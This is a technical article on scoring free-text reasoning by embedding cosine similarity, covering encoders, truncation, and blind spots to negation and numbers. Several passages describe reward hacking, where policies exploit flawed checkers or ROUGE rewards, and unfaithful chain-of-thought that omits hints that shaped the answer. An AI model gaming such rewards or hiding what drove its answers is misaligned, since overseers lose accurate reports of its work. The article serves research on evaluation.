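# Sentence-embedding cosine similarity as a reward or training target for free-text reasoning

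## What it means to score reasoning against a reference text

Sentence-embedding cosine similarity measures how alike two texts are. A neural network called an encoder turns each text into an embedding, which is a vector, or fixed-length list of numbers. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers use it to compare a language model's reasoning trace, its written steps towards an answer, with a reference trace that an expert or a stronger model wrote for the same question. The score takes little compute, varies continuously, and doesn't require a program that can check the answer. Some researchers use it only to evaluate models, while others also train models to increase it.

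A small case shows what is at stake. The question is: "You heat a sealed, rigid jar of air. What happens to the pressure inside?" An expert has written this reference:

> The jar is sealed and rigid, so no air escapes and the volume stays fixed. Heating makes the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often. The pressure therefore rises.

The first of three candidate answers paraphrases the reference: "Nothing can leave the container and its size does not change. Warmer gas particles travel quicker and strike the sides with greater force and frequency, which pushes the pressure up." The second copies the reference word for word, except that its last word is "falls". The third reaches the reference's conclusion by a different method: "By the ideal gas law, pressure times volume is proportional to temperature for a fixed amount of gas. The volume cannot change, so pressure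 must go up with temperature."

A physics teacher would accept the paraphrase and the gas-law answer and reject the altered copy. Counting shared words gives nearly the opposite order. The Jaccard index divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. It is 26/28 (0.93) for the altered copy, 6/45 (0.13) for the gas-law answer, and 3/50 (0.06) for the paraphrase, which shares only "the", "and" and "pressure" with the reference.

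The example is contrived, but the pattern also occurs in naturally written text. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited software that uses cosine similarity to decide whether two texts still mean the same thing. In his test texts, a naturally written reversal had a Jaccard index of about 0.72 with the original, while a full rewrite that kept the meaning had about 0.06. People reverse a statement by changing a word or two, but replace almost all the words when they restate it in their own. Encoders are meant to represent meaning regardless of wording, but they do so only partly. In one deployed system, the encoder gave a cosine of 0.9608 to two instructions, one to withhold a study drug and the other to administer it.

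### Similarity, correctness, validity, faithfulness

The cosine measures similarity to the reference, but people who use it usually want to know one of at least three other things.

| Candidate | Jaccard index with the reference | Final answer | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.06 | right | valid |
| Copy ending in "falls" | 0.93 | wrong | conclusion contradicts the steps before it |
| Gas-law answer | 0.13 | right | valid |

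Answer correctness is whether the final answer is right. Step validity is whether each step is true and follows from what precedes it. The two agree in the jar example, but they can differ. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper against treating written reasoning as an explanation of what a model did, gives the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The hypotenuse is 13 cm and the perimeter is 30 cm. A model may calculate the hypotenuse as 16, then a few lines later add "the hypotenuse length of 13" and arrive at 30. This text passes a check of the final answer, although carrying the 16 forward would give 33.

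Faithfulness is missing from the table because it cannot be judged from the texts alone. A trace is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. If someone adds a false hint to Barez and colleagues' triangle question, such as "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", the model may use the 32 and never mention the hint. In experiments that they review, researchers put an answer into the prompt and checked whether the model acknowledged its influence in the written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models are from early 2025, and Barez and colleagues also relay a warning from other researchers that such tests can overstate the problem. A faithful trace can still contain invalid steps if the model reasons badly and reports that reasoning accurately.

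Comparison with a reference cannot, even in principle, measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argued that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human-provided labels, because these reflect human expectations of what the model should do. An expert's reference trace is such a label. If a model used the gas law to answer the jar question, training it to write about molecules hitting walls would raise its similarity to the reference but make its explanation less faithful.

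Not all papers follow this usage. In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) trained a model for the Italian medical-school entrance exam with a cosine reward and reported better "explanation faithfulness". They based this on language models' comparisons of pairs of explanations for logical soundness, clarity, completeness and focus. Comparing finished texts does not show how either model reached its answer.

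### Why rules fall short, and what can stand in for them

A program that checks the reasoning would be simpler, but even final answers are hard to check by program. A program that compares strings of characters may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, though they are the same number. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. On mathematics, rule-based checkers hardly ever accept a wrong answer, and they recognise 86 to 93% of the right ones. On general science questions, they recognise only 35 to 58% of the right answers. An audit in the same survey tested four configurations of widely used checkers on mathematically identical rewrites of the reference answer. The strictest accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient 95.2%.

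An explanation is even harder to check with a rule. A rule can check whether the jar answer ends with "rises", but it can't list every sound way of getting there, and one that looked for "molecules" and "faster" would reject both good candidates and accept the bad one. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the final answer a single "verifiable dot" and point out that open-ended writing has none. A good response to a harmful request, for instance, may have to explain the risk, refuse, cite the relevant rule and offer a safer alternative, and it can do so in countless wordings.

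So researchers use some kind of comparison instead. The oldest kind counts words and needs the least computation, almost none. ROUGE, a family of measures from summarisation research, scores the overlap between a text and a reference. The variant ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed, and relates its length to the length of each text. It gives partial credit, but only for shared words and their order. The altered copy of the jar explanation keeps 33 of the reference's 34 words in place and would score 0.97. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) gives a shorter example. Against the reference "The cat sat on a mat", measures of this kind typically rate "The mat sat on a cat" above "My cat sat on a rug".

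Some training rewards still use word overlap. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) tested a reward for medical reasoning that multiplies the Jaccard index between a model's trace and a reference trace by a penalty for repetition. The paper acknowledges that this reward encourages a model to mention the right clinical entities but doesn't verify that the connections between them are logical.

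An LLM judge, a large language model instructed to grade or compare texts, is a more expensive option. It can in principle mark the gas-law answer correct even though it barely resembles the reference, and it can detect a reversed word or give partial credit. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) compared OpenAI's model o3 with rule-based checkers on mathematical answers. o3 credited partly correct sets and formulas with renamed symbols, which the rules missed, at the risk of being too generous. Pappone and colleagues object to using judges in training because they are slow and expensive, tend to prefer long answers, and may be fragile in languages with less training data. One of the studies that Gupta and Joshi collect found that judges approved a response consisting of a single colon.

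Embedding similarity falls between the two, which is most of its appeal. It takes one pass through a small network (Pappone and colleagues' encoder has 600 million parameters) and gives a graded score. A good encoder also places "the particles travel quicker" near "the molecules move faster", which a word count does not. But the score gives partial credit for closeness to one particular text. An answer that gets three out of four steps right may score lower than one that gets none right but stays on topic, because the calculation doesn't evaluate individual steps.

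### Evaluation, reward and training target

People use the score as a stand-in for quality when evaluating a model, as the reward in reinforcement learning, or as part of supervised training.

Evaluation is the most common setting, and the cosine's flaws matter least there because the texts are already written and the score does not change them. If two models rarely reverse a decisive word, a measure that overlooks reversals may still rank them correctly. In a typical example, *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares each generated explanation with a single reference and averages the results over the dataset. It reports the cosine alongside ROUGE-L and BERTScore, a measure that matches the two texts token by token through their embeddings. Evaluators can also add checks for the cosine's known weaknesses. *Reasoning on the Manifold* (2026),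 for example, separately tests whether the numbers in a text are preserved and whether the final answer matches.

A forgiving grader can also accept wrong answers. LlamaIndex, a library for building language-model applications, includes an answer grader that by default passes any answer whose cosine similarity with the reference is at least 0.8. Frias ran it with nine encoder configurations on his own test pairs, and it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers. His test sets are small and deliberately difficult, so these rates do not carry over to ordinary use, but they show that such a grader can fail on the cases people install it to handle.

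In reinforcement learning, a model (called the policy) writes an answer, a program gives it a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Pappone and colleagues use GRPO, which scores several answers to the same question and reinforces those above the group's average. Their reward adds the cosine term to one point for a correct final answer, one point for the required format, and a further reward for including a block of reasoning.

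Cosine similarity is calculated the same way whether it is used to evaluate a model or to train one. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that evaluation metrics and reward models do the same job of scoring how good a generated text is. In training, however, the score also affects what the policy writes next. Training reinforces whatever scores well, which includes texts that were scored too high as well as texts that were scored correctly.

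Summarisation research found years ago that ROUGE, a serviceable measure of summaries by people and models not trying to raise it, was a poor measure of summaries by a model trained to do so. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) first trained a model to predict the next word of human-written summaries, then trained it further with ROUGE-L as the reward. On news articles, its score on ROUGE-1, the variant that counts single words, rose from 38.30 to 41.16. Human raters scored 100 summaries from each model without knowing which model had written them, and readability fell from 6.76 to 4.18 out of 10. The rewarded model tended to end its summaries in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." A mixture of the two training methods gave a ROUGE-1 score of 39.87 and the best readability, 7.04.

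Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors in a reward mostly slow learning, while errors that the policy can learn to trigger may stop or ruin it. In one experiment they cite, a model trained with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions still reached 72% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 76% with clean rewards. In another, on simple arithmetic tasks, the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. High accuracy on a fixed set of texts does not protect a checker from being exploited. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that checkers built on language models were more accurate than rule-based ones on fixed texts but easier to exploit during training.

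The errors of cosine similarity depend on topic and wording, both of which a policy controls. A policy gains nothing by writing "falls" for "rises", and under a reward like that of Pappone and colleagues it would lose the point for the right answer. Trouble is more likely in the middle of the text. An answer that has the molecules moving slower but still ends in "the pressure therefore rises" keeps the correctness point and probably most of the similarity, so the reward does little to correct the mistake. The gas-law answer also earns the correctness point, but if the encoder places it further from the reference than a paraphrase, training will push the policy away from a good method.

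Supervised training avoids trial and error because the optimiser can follow the slope of the cosine directly, instead of waiting for a sample that happens to score well. To save time, *SemCoT* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) has a model reason in a handful of hidden vectors instead of long text. A small generator produces the vectors and is trained on a weighted sum of two goals. The first is that the large model produces the right answer from the vectors, and the second is that the vectors have a high cosine with the written reference reasoning, as measured by a purpose-built encoder. Because the reasoning is in vectors, nobody can read it to spot a wrong step.

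The score can also enter training through the data, when someone uses it to sort traces into good and bad examples for a later model. Gehrmann observes that people often use metrics to generate training data for reward models, and that few pay attention to which ones they use. A copy of the jar explanation that ends in "falls" could pass such a filter as a good example. Once a later model has learned from it, the error is hard to trace because the cosine is no longer part of the system.

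## How an encoder turns a text into a vector and two vectors into a score

A filter accepts or rejects the copy of the jar explanation that ends in "falls" based on how close the encoder places it to the reference. The encoder compresses each text separately into a single vector, so a difference between the two texts can lower the score only if the vectors preserve it.

### From text to score

The encoder first splits the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. RoBERTa, a language model that many encoders build on, has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and processes at most 512 at a time, according to *RoBERTa base model*, its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Each token starts with a fixed vector. In *RoBERTa* (2019), as in the earlier model BERT, the tokens then pass through a transformer, a stack of layers that change each token's vector according to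 the tokens around it. The resulting vectors are called contextual token vectors, and the word "falls" gets a different one in "the pressure falls" than in "Niagara Falls".

RoBERTa learned to produce its vectors through training that selected 15% of the tokens, replaced most of them with a placeholder, and had the model predict the originals. This teaches a model which words suit a context. Many sentences about pressure accept either "rises" or "falls", so this training only weakly pushes the vectors for the two words apart.

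The next step, pooling, turns the token vectors into one. *DefSent* (2021), a paper on sentence embeddings, describes three options: take the vector of the marker that opens the text, average all the token vectors, or take the largest value in each coordinate. The encoder all-roberta-large-v1, a RoBERTa model for comparing sentences, uses the average. The result is a vector of 1,024 numbers, according to ATYUN's *all roberta large v1*, a Chinese copy of the model's documentation. The software then normalises this vector by dividing it by its length, so that its new length is 1.

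The cosine of two vectors u and v is

> cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u · v multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the products, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. For normalised vectors the denominator is 1, so the dot product alone gives the score. It can run from −1 to 1. In practice text embeddings mostly give values between 0 and 1, as Breuer and Meyer (2024), in *Focusing on Students, not Machines*, a thesis on grading students' answers automatically, point out.

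Averaging the token vectors ignores their order. If every word had one fixed vector, "The cat sat on a mat" and "The mat sat on a cat" would have the same average and a cosine of exactly 1. An encoder can separate them only because each token's vector also reflects the words around it, and how well it does so depends on what the encoder learned after the gap-filling stage.

### What the training pulls together

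*Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) found that, without further training, averaging BERT's outputs often worked worse than averaging GloVe vectors, an older set that gives each word the same vector in every context. BERT can also compare two texts by reading them in one input, where the tokens of each can interact with those of the other. But this requires a separate pass for every pair, and a single search query would have taken over 50 hours.

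*Sentence-BERT* fine-tunes BERT or RoBERTa to produce useful vectors for single sentences. Two copies of the network with identical weights each read one sentence, producing vectors u and v. A small classifier takes u, v and |u − v|, the absolute difference in each coordinate, and predicts whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The training examples come from SNLI and MultiNLI, two collections that people labelled for this purpose. This training does not use cosine, which is computed only when someone compares the finished vectors. The classifier can recognise a contradiction from any pattern in its inputs, so the training does not require contradictory sentences to have a low cosine.

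SimCSE, which Tianyu Gao and colleagues published in 2021, includes the cosine in the training objective. Its supervised version takes a sentence from the same collections and trains the encoder to raise the cosine between that sentence and one it implies. The training also lowers the sentence's cosine with one that contradicts it and with the unrelated sentences in the same training batch. This is called a contrastive objective.

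The contrastive training of all-roberta-large-v1 relied mostly on the unrelated sentences. Each batch held 256 pairs of texts that belong together. Given the first text of a pair, the model had to pick out its partner from among the second texts in the batch. For pair i, with first text aᵢ and second text bᵢ, the loss is

> Lᵢ = −log [ exp(cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)/τ) ]

The sum runs over the second text of every pair in the batch, including the correct one. The constant τ, called the temperature, sets how strongly the loss reacts to small differences in cosine. Supervised SimCSE uses the same formula and adds the contradicting sentences to the sum.

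In a made-up example, τ is 0.05, and a text has a cosine of 0.8 with its partner and 0.2 with each of the other 255 candidates. The loss is then 0.002, so training on this example changes the encoder very little. If one of the 255 is replaced by a sentence that reverses the partner's meaning and has a cosine of 0.79 with the text, the loss rises to 0.60, and training lowers that cosine. But random sampling from a huge collection will hardly ever put such a sentence in the batch, so recognising the topic is nearly always enough to find the partner.

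The training data contains 1.12 billion pairs of texts treated as belonging together, and about 65% are Reddit comments. Among the rest, ATYUN lists 116 million pairs of abstracts from papers where one cites the other, 77 million pairs of duplicate questions and 64 million questions with answers. A paper may cite another to refute it, and a Reddit reply often disagrees with the comment above it, but the loss still pulls their vectors closer together. The loss has no term for whether a text is true, so it treats two posts that repeat the same misconception like any other pair.

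Sentences labelled for implication and contradiction account for 277,230 of the 1.12 billion, or about one in 4,000. Training sampled the collections by preset weights, not by size, so the share in the batches may differ. A few of the other collections come as triplets, which normally include a text chosen as a non-match. Even supervised SimCSE, which has a contradiction for every example, learns only how two sentences relate, so if the first is false, training pushes a true sentence that contradicts it away from it.

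Newer encoders now do much of this work. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, names the E5 and BGE families, which apply the same contrastive recipe on a larger scale, and E5-Mistral and SFR-Embedding-Mistral, which adapt a seven-billion-parameter language model. Sentence Transformers is the most common library for such encoders, and the opening example in its *Pretrained Models* documentation now loads Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. According to the same documentation, a high rank on the public leaderboard does not guarantee good results on a user's own task. This caution is especially relevant to reasoning traces, which are longer than most of the sentences in these collections and differ from one another in smaller ways.

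### Where the encoder stops reading

The documentation of all-roberta-large-v1 gives a default input limit of 128 tokens (word pieces), the same length used in training. The English jar reference fits easily, but a trace with several paragraphs of working does not.

The limit in force may be different. Hugging Face's *all-roberta-large-v1 / tokenizer_config.json*, a settings file from a converted copy of the model, lists maximums of both 128 and 512. The Sentence Transformers library reads its limit from another file, sentence_bert_config.json, which is also in the official repository, Sentence Transformers' *all-roberta-large-v1*. In *max model size / max seq length*, paulmoonraker asked about a similar conflict in the related model all-mpnet-base-v2, and the library's maintainer, Tom Aarsen, replied that sentence_bert_config.json takes priority over the tokeniser's setting. In *Max Input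 Length Documentation*, sondalex pointed out that the documentation for another related model, all-mpnet-base-v1, listed 128 while the loaded model reported 512. It is safest to print the loaded model's `max_seq_length` before scoring anything.

The converted copy's settings drop tokens from the end of the text. With a limit of 128, a trace of 600 tokens loses its last 472, almost four fifths. Two traces that share their first 128 tokens get a cosine of exactly 1, even if one concludes that the pressure rises and the other that it falls. Many traces also open by restating the question, so all the candidates share part of the text that the encoder processes. A limit of 512 would still cut the last 88 tokens, which is where a trace that argues towards its conclusion states it.

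Evidence from ordinary documents suggests that the missing text matters. In *Attention over pre-trained Sentence Embeddings for Long Document Classification* (2023), a RoBERTa sentence encoder with a 512-token limit classified documents within the limit with 95.6% accuracy and longer ones with 92.8%. In a second set of results, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 89.1%. Long documents may be harder to classify, but when another network combined the encoder's vectors for separate sentences, accuracy improved as more of the document was included, especially for long documents.

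Raising the limit does not fully solve the problem, because an encoder trained on short texts may handle long ones badly. In the Hugging Face discussion *"max_seq_length": 512 in sentence_bert_config.json*, Aarsen tested a small encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, on a search task using scientific texts about Covid. He changed only the limit and scored, from 0 to 1, how well the top ten results put relevant documents first.

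| Limit in tokens | Search quality |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.252 |
| 16 | 0.530 |
| 32 | 0.597 |
| 64 | 0.555 |
| 128 | 0.513 |
| 256 | 0.472 |
| 512 | 0.461 |

The encoder did best when given only the first 32 tokens. This result comes from one model on one dataset, and the task rewards finding the right topic, which is usually clear from a scientific text's title or first sentence. The result doesn't show that a reasoning trace is best scored on its first 32 tokens, but it does show that additional text can make the vector worse, even for finding the right topic, which is what the encoder does best.

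Some researchers avoid the problem by encoding each sentence separately. *Semantic Alignment Between Normative Theories of Ethics and the European Union* (2026), which compares texts on ethics with the EU's AI Act, does this and counts the sentences that still exceed the limits of its eight encoders. In the worst case, an encoder with a 100-token limit truncated 6% of the sentences in the Act's preamble. Encoding a reasoning trace this way includes its conclusion, but the user then has to decide how to pair the sentences of one trace with those of another.

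### Why one changed word barely moves the vector

Even when the whole text fits, the average dilutes each token. Suppose that a text has n tokens, that their vectors all have length 1, and that every pair of them is at right angles. The sum of the vectors then has length √n. (The average points in the same direction as the sum, so the cosine is the same for both.) Replace one token by another whose vector is at right angles to all the rest. The old and new sums share n − 1 vectors, so their dot product is n − 1, and both have length √n. The cosine is therefore

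> (n − 1) / (√n · √n) = (n − 1) / n

At n = 20 this is 0.95, and at n = 200 it is 0.995, even if the one changed word is the conclusion. If the jar reference had one such token for each of its 34 words, changing "rises" to "falls" would leave a cosine of 33/34, or 0.97. ROUGE-L gives the altered copy the same value, because under these assumptions the cosine is the share of words the two texts have in common.

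A negation often adds a word instead of replacing one. Under the same assumptions, inserting "not" into a 20-token text leaves a cosine of √(20/21), about 0.976. Longer errors also have a small effect on the cosine when the text is long. Replacing a whole 20-token step in a 200-token trace with an invalid one leaves the cosine at 0.90, the same as changing two words in a 20-word sentence.

Unlike this simplification, contextual encoders do not give words with related meanings vectors at right angles, so a paraphrase can score well even though it shares almost no words with the reference. The same property makes reversals harder to detect. If the vectors for "rises" and "falls" have a cosine of 0.6, the score for 20 tokens increases from 0.95 to 0.98, because the formula becomes (n − 1 + 0.6)/n.

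But the transformer's layers also let one word change the vectors of all the others. If replacing "rises" with "falls" rotated every token's vector to a cosine of 0.7 with its original, while the vectors of different tokens stayed orthogonal, the pooled cosine would be 0.7 at any length. So an encoder can in principle react strongly to a single word. The contrastive loss seldom trains it to do so, because matching a text to its partner in a random batch rarely depends on one word. The 0.9608 that Frias found for two opposite drug instructions is about what the simple formula predicts for a short sentence, though measurements on many pairs would be needed to establish how typical it is.

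### Why unrelated texts can score high

The vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) share only their first coordinate. Their dot product is 9 and each has length √10, so their cosine is 0.9. Setting the first coordinate to 0 in both gives (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0.

Once the vectors have length 1, the cosine is a sum with one term for each coordinate. In this example, the first term accounts for all of the 0.9. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, use this sum to interpret scores. They rotate and rescale the embeddings using independent component analysis, a statistical method, to make the axes easier to interpret. Each term then represents how much meaning the two texts share along one axis. A user could in principle see whether a high score for two explanations came from their subject matter or from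 something closer to what they claim.

In some encoders, almost every text has a large component in the same few directions. This is called anisotropy, which means that the vectors vary a lot along a few directions and little along the rest, or crowd into a narrow cone. Parupudi tested how much it matters with 19 encoders, seven datasets of sentence pairs and 19 ways of comparing vectors. He measured crowding by the share of the total variance that lies in the single most variable coordinate. Nine encoders had a share above 1%, his threshold for calling an encoder crowded.

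On the ten well-spread encoders, the best alternative to cosine raised the rank correlation with human labels by an average of only 0.001. On the crowded encoders, the gain was 0.055, and comparing only the rank order of the coordinates achieved nearly all of it. RoBERTa without fine-tuning gained 0.057. Most encoders with contrastive training were well spread, but E5-Mistral was crowded even though it was trained on cosine. When Parupudi removed the dominant directions from the crowded encoders, cosine recovered most of the lost correlation. He notes that this does not conclusively show that those directions caused the loss, because removing a direction also removes whatever else it encodes.

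A modern encoder probably has little of the crowding that affects all texts alike, but the vectors of reasoning traces that answer the same question still share a component, because the traces have the same subject. Every answer about the jar mentions gas, heat and pressure, so the large first coordinate in the example could also stand for the topic. Removing the directions that dominate across a whole collection would leave this one in place, because it is specific to the question. The scores for good and bad answers may then all fall in a narrow band near the top, and anyone using them as a reward may have to rescale them first.

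The position of that band varies between encoders. In an example from Sentence Transformers' documentation, instructor-large gives a question about where a yam plant stores its food a cosine of 0.88 with a passage about yams and 0.70 with a passage about the US Fair Housing Act. In another example, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B gives a question about the Red Planet a cosine of 0.61 with a sentence on the reddish colour of Mars, 0.44 with one on Jupiter and 0.19 with one on photosynthesis. The unrelated passage about housing law thus scores higher on the first encoder than the relevant sentence about Mars does on the second. A fixed threshold such as LlamaIndex's 0.8 therefore means little until someone has checked it against the particular encoder.

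Cosine can also understate similarity. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, compared the cosines of BERT's word vectors with human judgements and found that cosine underestimates the similarity of frequent words, even between two uses of the same word. Their result concerns single words, so it applies more directly to token-level measures such as BERTScore than to pooled vectors.

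*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) raises a more fundamental objection. Its proof covers only linear models of the kind used to recommend films, though people often cite the paper as a general case against cosine. These models learn a vector for each user and each item, and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two.

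Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has (2, 1). The predictions are 3 and 1, and the cosine between the films is 0. If we multiply the first coordinate of every film by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every user by 10, the user becomes (0.2, 1) and the predictions are still 3 and 1. But the films become (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine is 0.98. If training depends only on the predictions, it does not favor either version, so the cosine between films is arbitrary.

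Steck and colleagues prove that one common way of training these models leaves this freedom. In an extreme case, a permissible choice of scale gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. A second common method, which penalises large user vectors and large item vectors separately, fixes the scale and makes the cosines unique, though not necessarily good. The experiments use simulated data, with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups, and how clearly the cosines recover the groups depends on the scale. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, but they don't prove or test this.

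One remedy it proposes is to train on the cosine itself, as supervised SimCSE and all-roberta-large-v1 do. The proof does not carry over to these models, because stretching one coordinate of their embeddings would change the cosines and therefore the loss. The proof applies more closely to the original Sentence-BERT classifier, where stretching a coordinate of u and v and shrinking the matching classifier weights would leave every prediction unchanged, so the labels alone do not determine the cosine. The Sentence Transformers library distributes some of its search encoders in two versions, one tuned for the dot product and one for the cosine. Anyone who scores reasoning by cosine with the dot-product version is relying on angles that training did not directly control.

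## How the score reacts to paraphrase, negation, changed numbers and changed facts

Developers usually choose an encoder by how well its cosines correlate with people's ratings of how similar pairs of sentences are. A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (Chiang, Chuang and colleagues, 2023) reports an average correlation of 0.81 for all-roberta-large-v1 on the standard benchmarks, so that encoder's cosines match human ratings fairly well.

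Shared words alone can predict much of how people rate sentence similarity. Blagec, Xu and colleagues tested several methods on 100 expert-rated pairs of sentences from biomedical articles (*Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain*, 2021, first published in 2019). Their best embedding model had a correlation of 0.819 with the ratings, compared with 0.751 for the Jaccard index, an overlap measure that needs no training. A regression that combined embeddings with measures of shared words and letters reached 0.871. In ordinary pairs like these, sentences with similar meanings also tend to share words, so a high correlation does not show whether an encoder follows meaning or wording.

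The ratings also reflect topic more than truth. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that the lowest score on the usual scale is for texts on different topics. "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" are both about the horse's colour, so they are far from the bottom of this scale. Tu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity*, found a related problem in a dataset where people rated sentence pairs on one stated aspect, such as the number of people in a scene. Two numbers are either equal or not, so a five-point scale doesn't suit them. When the researchers relabelled 2,834 of the pairs under stricter rules, they disagreed with 55% of the original labels. They also give "No meat" and "Meat included" as opposite answers that an encoder may place close together.

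The benchmarks contain few pairs that would expose such mistakes. Chiang and colleagues used ROUGE-1 to measure single-word overlap within pairs and found averages of 56% and 61% in two popular benchmarks. A reasoning trace with one wrong word overlaps nearly 100% with the correct version, so finding out how an encoder treats it requires a different kind of test.

### Negation and opposites

Blagec and colleagues made an early attempt by editing some of their biomedical sentences by hand. In one set they negated the sentence, and in another they replaced a word with its opposite. They then compared the average cosines with those of the pairs that experts had rated as highly similar. Three of the six models show the pattern:

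| Pairs | Sent2vec | Paragraph Vector | fastText (skip-gram) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly similar (11 pairs) | 0.706 | 0.652 | 0.971 |
| Negated (13 pairs) | 0.967 | 0.930 | 0.979 |
| Opposite word (7 pairs) | 0.983 | 0.968 | 0.989 |

The contradictions scored higher than the genuine matches with all six models. The sets were so small that the researchers did not test for statistical significance. The models are also older than the transformer encoders now in use.

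Chiang and colleagues built a much larger dataset, HEROS, by making six altered versions of each of 1,000 sentences from Reddit comments. Four versions replace a verb or adjective with a synonym, an antonym, a misspelling or another word that fits the context. The other two negate the sentence in different places. In "That boosted my self-esteem", for example, "boosted" becomes "increased", "lowered" or "booste". The researchers ran 60 encoders on the pairs and rescaled the cosines so that 0 is the average for two random sentences and 1 is the score for identical ones. This corrects for encoders that give every pair a high score.

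The results depended mainly on the encoder's training data. Encoders trained only on questions and their answers barely reacted to negation, which makes sense because "yes, it is" and "no, it isn't" both answer the same question. Encoders trained on paraphrases and on sentences labelled for implication and contradiction reacted strongly to negations and antonyms, except for MiniLM L3, one of the smaller encoders in the group. A third group, which includes all-roberta-large-v1, was trained on the huge mixed collection, in which labelled contradictions are a tiny share. Most encoders in that group rated a sentence as more similar to its negation than to a version reworded with synonyms.

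The size of the edit may explain part of that last result, since inserting "not" changes an average of token vectors less than replacing a word does. But it cannot explain why other encoders ranked the same pairs in the opposite order. This difference between encoders also doesn't show up in their benchmark averages. A smaller RoBERTa encoder trained on paraphrases averages 81.12 out of 100, against 81.07 for all-roberta-large-v1, yet its similarity for negated pairs is far lower.

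Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, controlled for the size of the edit by inserting either "not" or an article such as "the" at random places in Dutch and English sentences. They then compared the two distributions of cosines. An overlap of 0 means the cosines completely separate the two kinds of insertion, and 1 means they don't separate them at all. For LaBSE, a multilingual encoder, the overlap was 0.36 on short English sentences from the web and 0.56 when longer sentences were included. For a Dutch model, it rose from 0.09 to 0.29 in the same comparison. These increases match what the pooling arithmetic predicts for longer texts.

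The study is less conclusive than its design suggests. TF-IDF, which only counts words and gives rare ones more weight, had an overlap of 0.30 on short Dutch descriptions of job skills. It doesn't model negation, so it probably separated insertions of "not" from insertions of "the" because "not" is rarer, and a neural encoder could do the same. For another encoder, MPNet, inserting a single word lowered some cosines to nearly −1. This is so unlike other findings on sentence encoders that the figures for MPNet deserve little weight.

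Cosine similarity can be higher for an edit that contradicts a sentence than for a harmless rewording. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using the encoder SONAR. The original sentence says that additional funding "may be available" for a grant programme. Changing this to "may very well be available" adds two words and gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while changing it to "may not be available" adds one word and gave 0.98. A reward based on this encoder would have scored the contradiction higher, though one example cannot show how often this happens.

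### Numbers, entities and relations

In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested whether embeddings preserve the size of a number. Each of their 1,000 items is a finance question with two answers that differ only in the figure. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gives an investor a 20% stake and the other gives her 5%. An encoder succeeds if the question has a higher cosine with the correct answer than with the wrong one, so random guessing would score 50%.

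Across 13 encoders and 18 ways of writing the numbers, average accuracy was 54%. The smaller encoders averaged 51%, and those adapted from large language models averaged 56%. On whole numbers from 1 to 999, plain RoBERTa scored 50.8%, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 scored 50.6%, and the best encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, scored 53.7%. Accuracy varied widely with number format. NV-Embed-v2 reached 74.2% on numbers such as 0.8, while the 13 encoders averaged exactly 50% on four-digit whole numbers.

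This task is harder than noticing that a number has changed, because the question's vector has to be nearer to 20% than to 5%, which requires something like a comparison of sizes. If a reference trace gives a hypotenuse of 13 cm and a candidate gives 16 cm, the cosine will fall a little as long as their vectors differ. But the result does suggest that the size of the fall will have little to do with how wrong the number is, so a rounding difference might lower the score as much as an error of a factor of ten.

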